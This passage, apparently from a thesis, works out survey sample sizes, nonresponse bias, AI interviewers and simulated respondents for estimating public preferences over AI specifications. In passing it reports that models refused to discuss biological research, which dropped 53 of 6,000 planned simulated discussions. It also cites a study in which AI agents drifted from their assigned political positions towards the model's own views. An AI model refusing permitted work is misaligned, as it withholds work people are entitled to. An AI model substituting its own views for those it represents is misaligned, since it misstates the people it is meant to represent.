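The first two rows combine Hoeffding's bound with the union bound. The Nash figures are 21 times as large because the logarithms have a range of 4.6. A sample that contains a share f of the population misses all ten of the worst-off people with probability $(1-f)^{10}$, which falls to 0.001 when f = 0.499. The last row allows the ten people to differ between options.

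A tolerance of 0.02 limits the regret to 0.04. In the running example, this is enough to rule out option C under both the utilitarian and Nash rules, but not to choose between A and B.

Measuring the variance can greatly reduce the sample size needed for the Nash estimate. In the worst case, half the population is at the floor and the other half is at 1, which gives the logarithms a standard deviation of 2.3. Under option A, the standard deviation is only 0.34. If the surveyor knows in advance that no option has a larger spread than A, Bernstein's bound requires about 10,500 people instead of 385,000. If the variance has to be estimated from the same sample, the requirement is roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people, depending on the version of the bound. The saving is possible only if few people are near the floor, and noisy reports could push many people there.

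No similar method helps with maximin. Sampling one of the ten worst-off people doesn't show the surveyor that this person is among the ten, and if reports are noisy, the surveyor may not recognise that the person's gain is low. Averaging over the worst-off 10% is far more practical. With δ = 0.001 and the same tolerance, it requires sampling at most about 600,000 people if the estimates are approximately normal.

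If each person rates only 20 of the 1,000 options, chosen at random, estimating the mean gain takes about 900,000 people instead of 18,000. Inferring people's views on the other options would avoid this increase, but errors in that inference don't shrink as the sample grows.

### How nonresponse changes the figures

The 18,000 people have to be a random sample. Suppose half the population gains 1 from an option and the other half gains 0. If 22% of the first group and 20% of the second respond, the estimated mean approaches 0.524 instead of 0.50. That error of 0.024 exceeds the tolerance of 0.02.

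The Nash product is more sensitive to unequal response rates. If the losers are at the floor of 0.01, the same response rates put the mean log gain off by 0.11, more than five times the tolerance. Even response rates of 20.4% and 20% would push the error past the tolerance. For the mean gain, if the correlation between people's gains and whether they answer were as large as the one Meng estimated for Trump voters, 18,000 answers from ten million people would be only about as accurate as answers from 70 people chosen at random.

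A surveyor who assumes nothing about the people who don't answer has to allow for their mean gain being anywhere from 0 to 1. A 50% response rate then leaves the population mean uncertain by 0.25 in either direction. Keeping this part of the error to 0.02 requires a 96% response rate.

It can therefore be better to invite fewer people and follow up more persistently. A survey that invites 2,000 people and gets answers from 90% has a worst-case error of about 0.11, allowing for both sampling error and the unknown answers of non-respondents. A survey that invites 90,000 and gets answers from 20% has a worst-case error of about 0.41, despite collecting ten times as many answers. Its result is hardly informative without assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

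### The size of real public-input exercises

AI developers have already run surveys that nominally meet the sample size for estimating the mean gain. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people in the United States in November and December 2025, in the first wave of its Anthropic Public Record series. Respondents came from the polling company YouGov's online panel, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Weights then matched the sample to the census.

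Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is larger still. An AI interviewer spoke with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Anthropic published the study in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

Exercises tied more closely to the behaviour of models are smaller. OpenAI collected input from more than 1,000 people worldwide on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It turned their answers into proposals for internal review, then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility, so even a perfectly accurate survey would not have determined the outcome. In a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people took part in dividing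 budgets for AI safety.

None of these exercises measured people's gains from each specification on a list. The table shows the tolerance each sample size would have allowed if the exercise had measured gains for 1,000 options, with a random sample, exact reports and δ = 0.001.

| Exercise | People | Tolerance, mean gain | Tolerance, mean log gain with floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | 746 | 0.099 | 0.45 |
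| OpenAI, Model Spec | About 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic, US survey | 51,993 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| Anthropic, interviews | 80,508 | 0.009 | 0.044 |

Both Anthropic samples are large enough to estimate the mean gain but too small for the worst-case Nash bound. Neither is a simple random sample. Anthropic reports a national margin of ±0.6 percentage points for its survey, which is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 people would give. The difference between that number and the actual sample size is probably due to weighting, since the survey aimed for similar numbers of people from large and small states. State margins range from ±2.6 to ±9.1 points. These margins cover only sampling error, and the published method doesn't include a response rate.

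The interviews covered only people with accounts on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which could bias the results. In the US survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 64% of all respondents. Interviewing only those daily users would therefore underestimate worry by 10 percentage points, however large the sample. Claude account holders include occasional users, so their views may be closer to the public's, but they are still not a random sample of the public.

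The top hope for AI also differed between the two Anthropic exercises. In the survey, 48% chose curing diseases as one of their top three hopes. In the interviews, the most common answer was professional excellence, at 18.8%, while 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve large problems such as disease and poverty. The exercises sampled different populations and also asked different questions. Survey respondents picked three items from a list of 17, whereas interviewees described what AI would do for them if they had a magic wand. Merging the two datasets would therefore increase the sample size but leave no clear quantity to estimate.

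### AI-run interviews

AI interviewers make large samples much cheaper. They can also explain a technical option and ask follow-up questions, which a form can't. Anthropic first tried its interviewer on 1,250 professionals, of whom 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative jobs. The later increase to 80,508 interviews shows that the method scales, but the number of interviews doesn't measure accuracy.

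When a single AI interviewer questions the whole sample, the answers can share errors, a problem that a team of human interviewers mostly avoids. If the errors in any two interviews have a correlation of κ, the variance that noise adds to the mean approaches κν² instead of zero as the sample grows. With ν = 0.22, as in the Lebanese standard-gamble study, and κ = 0.02, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.031 even with 80,000 interviews, which exceeds the whole tolerance of 0.02. The error would cancel between options if the interviewer influenced all the answers equally, but it could remain if the interviewer described some options more favourably than others.

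A surveyor can measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different AI models, different instructions and some human interviewers. With ten interviewers, the remaining standard deviation in the example falls to about 0.01 if the errors shared across each interviewer's reports are independent of the other interviewers' errors. But models with similar training may make the same errors, so the human interviewers are an important check.

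Classification adds another source of error. In the Anthropic study, Claude sorted each person's main hope into one category. If an AI system converted interviews into utilities instead, the surveyor would need people to confirm a random sample of the results. The surveyor could do this simply by showing each person their own implied ranking, as interviewers do in the UK's EQ-5D-5L study.

### Simulated respondents

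A developer could also produce ten million answers by having a language model respond as if it were each person, but these would be predictions rather than reports. Anthis and colleagues built simulated people with detailed life stories while developing their system, but don't intend them as accurate forecasts of human behaviour.

Anthis and colleagues' first experiment shows one way simulations can mislead. AI agents represented simulated people in 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the resulting policies. A surveyor relying on these simulations might conclude that the choice of specification hardly matters. The team then switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced more disagreement.

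In 5,947 budget discussions, an agent had more influence on the result if its simulated person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Its influence also increased when it stated preferences as numbers or spoke later, and varied with the underlying language model. The group's budget therefore doesn't come from a known welfare rule with equal weights, so the usual bounds don't apply to it. The other 53 of the 6,000 planned discussions were dropped because models refused to discuss biological research, so nonresponse depended on the topic.

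The 746 participants in the human experiment preferred speaking in the discussion themselves to having an agent speak for them, and preferred an agent to giving input to a single AI system. On average, agents closed 68% of the gap between the single system and direct participation in reported satisfaction, and 82% in perceived fairness. These percentages don't validate simulated answers, because people can be satisfied with an agent that misstates their utilities.

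The validation figures that matter for estimation are the average error of the simulation and its correlation with real answers. Suppose the surveyor simulates a very large random sample of M people, and also questions a random sample S of n people. Write $s_i$ for person i's simulated gain. The estimate

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-s_i)$$

uses the real answers to correct the average error of the simulated ones. It is unbiased even if the simulation is poor. If the surveyor gives the simulated answers the best possible weight, in both terms, the variance is about $(1-r^2)\sigma^2/n$, where r is the correlation between real and simulated gains.

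| Correlation r | Real people needed for the precision of 1,000 without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

Simulation can therefore reduce the number of people a surveyor must question, but not to zero. Noise in real reports also limits the saving. If the reports have a reliability of 0.6 and the simulation can't predict their noise, r can't exceed √0.6 (about 0.77), so the saving is at most 60%.

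The correlation also has to hold for the options at stake. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which AI representatives predicted people's policy choices better than political orientation did, but also a study in which agents drifted from their assigned political positions towards the model's own views. A model may predict popular opinions well and still fail for a small group with unusual needs. The Nash product and maximin depend heavily on such people, but the failure would barely lower a correlation calculated over the whole population.

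Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, suggest a more transparent way to extrapolate from a limited number of answers. They collected people's preferences between AI responses to contested prompts and explicit criteria for judging the responses. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings outside the sample. If similar criteria could also predict gains, people could rate 1,000 options indirectly, and inspect and correct the criteria that represent them.

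### What a specification should disclose

A reader can't judge a preference estimate from the proof certificate, so the specification should also describe the survey. Anthropic's survey is a useful starting point, since its appendix gives the population, dates, quotas, weighting and margins of error. These details matter because the weights matched the sample to all residents aged 16 and over, including people who are never online, but the survey covered only internet users.

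The table sets out a disclosure for an imaginary specification chosen by the Nash rule.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Ten million residents aged 16 and over; the sampling list covers 97% of them |
| Rule | Mean log gain over individuals, with the status quo as the disagreement point |
| Floor | 0.01; the chosen option stays first at 0.001 but not at 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0.70, from 200 people who answered again after two weeks |
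| Response rate | 62%, including follow-up of a random sample of non-respondents |
| Tolerance | 0.05 in mean log gain, with a failure probability of 0.001 for the sampling error of all 1,000 options together |
| Expiry date | One year after the survey |

The entry for the rule should also state whether the gains belong to individuals or groups, since that choice alone can change the result. If the choice of floor determines which option wins, the public should know, because choosing it is then as much a political decision as a statistical one. The specification should report reliability together with the standard deviation of the noise, which directly affects the logarithm.

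The tolerance should cover nonresponse and changes in opinion as well as sampling error. In this example, it allows 0.02 for sampling error, 0.02 for nonresponse that the follow-up didn't resolve, and 0.01 for changes in opinion. If earlier surveys suggest that mean log gains change by up to 0.01 a year, the specification expires after one year. The allowances for nonresponse and changes in opinion are judgements, so the stated failure probability doesn't cover them. The disclosure should list them separately.

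Anthropic intends to repeat its survey regularly and treats the first wave as a baseline. Repeated surveys would allow the specification's expiry date to be based on measured changes in responses. The specification should also expire early if a new option appears or the AI system gains an ability that respondents didn't consider, since their ratings wouldn't cover it.

### If preferences change while people answer

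All these calculations assume that people have a fixed utility to estimate, which may not be true. Anthis and colleagues found that participants changed their policy views significantly in every process, and changed them more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them. In Anthropic's interviews, many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families.

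If people learn something that improves their judgement, their earlier answer isn't necessarily the right one to use. In one version of the thesis, Ammann hopes for specifications close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". The surveyor can make this precise by defining a person's utility as their answer after a fixed procedure, such as reading certain arguments and discussing them for a day. The surveyor can then use a random sample to estimate what the whole population would say after the same procedure.

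This definition can require a larger sample, because people who discuss the options together no longer give independent answers. If 18,000 people discuss the options in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the mean is 1.9 times as large. In the worst case, everyone in a group ends up with the same view, and the bound requires 18,000 groups, or 180,000 people.

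The objection is harder to answer if people have no view until someone asks, a possibility that Ghafouri and colleagues raise. A larger sample would then only measure the effect of the wording or the interviewer more precisely. To test for this, the surveyor can randomly split the sample between two reasonable procedures. With 9,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.0075, so a difference of 0.02 would probably be visible. If the procedures give different means but the same ranking, the surveyor can widen the tolerance to include both. If they rank the options differently, the survey doesn't identify a best specification, and someone with the authority to decide has to choose between the procedures or keep the status quo.

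Another response is to let the outcome change as people's views change. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a web platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, and the group's output can change when individual views do. But a proof applies to one fixed specification, so each revision would need a new proof, and between revisions the system would follow preferences that some people no longer hold.
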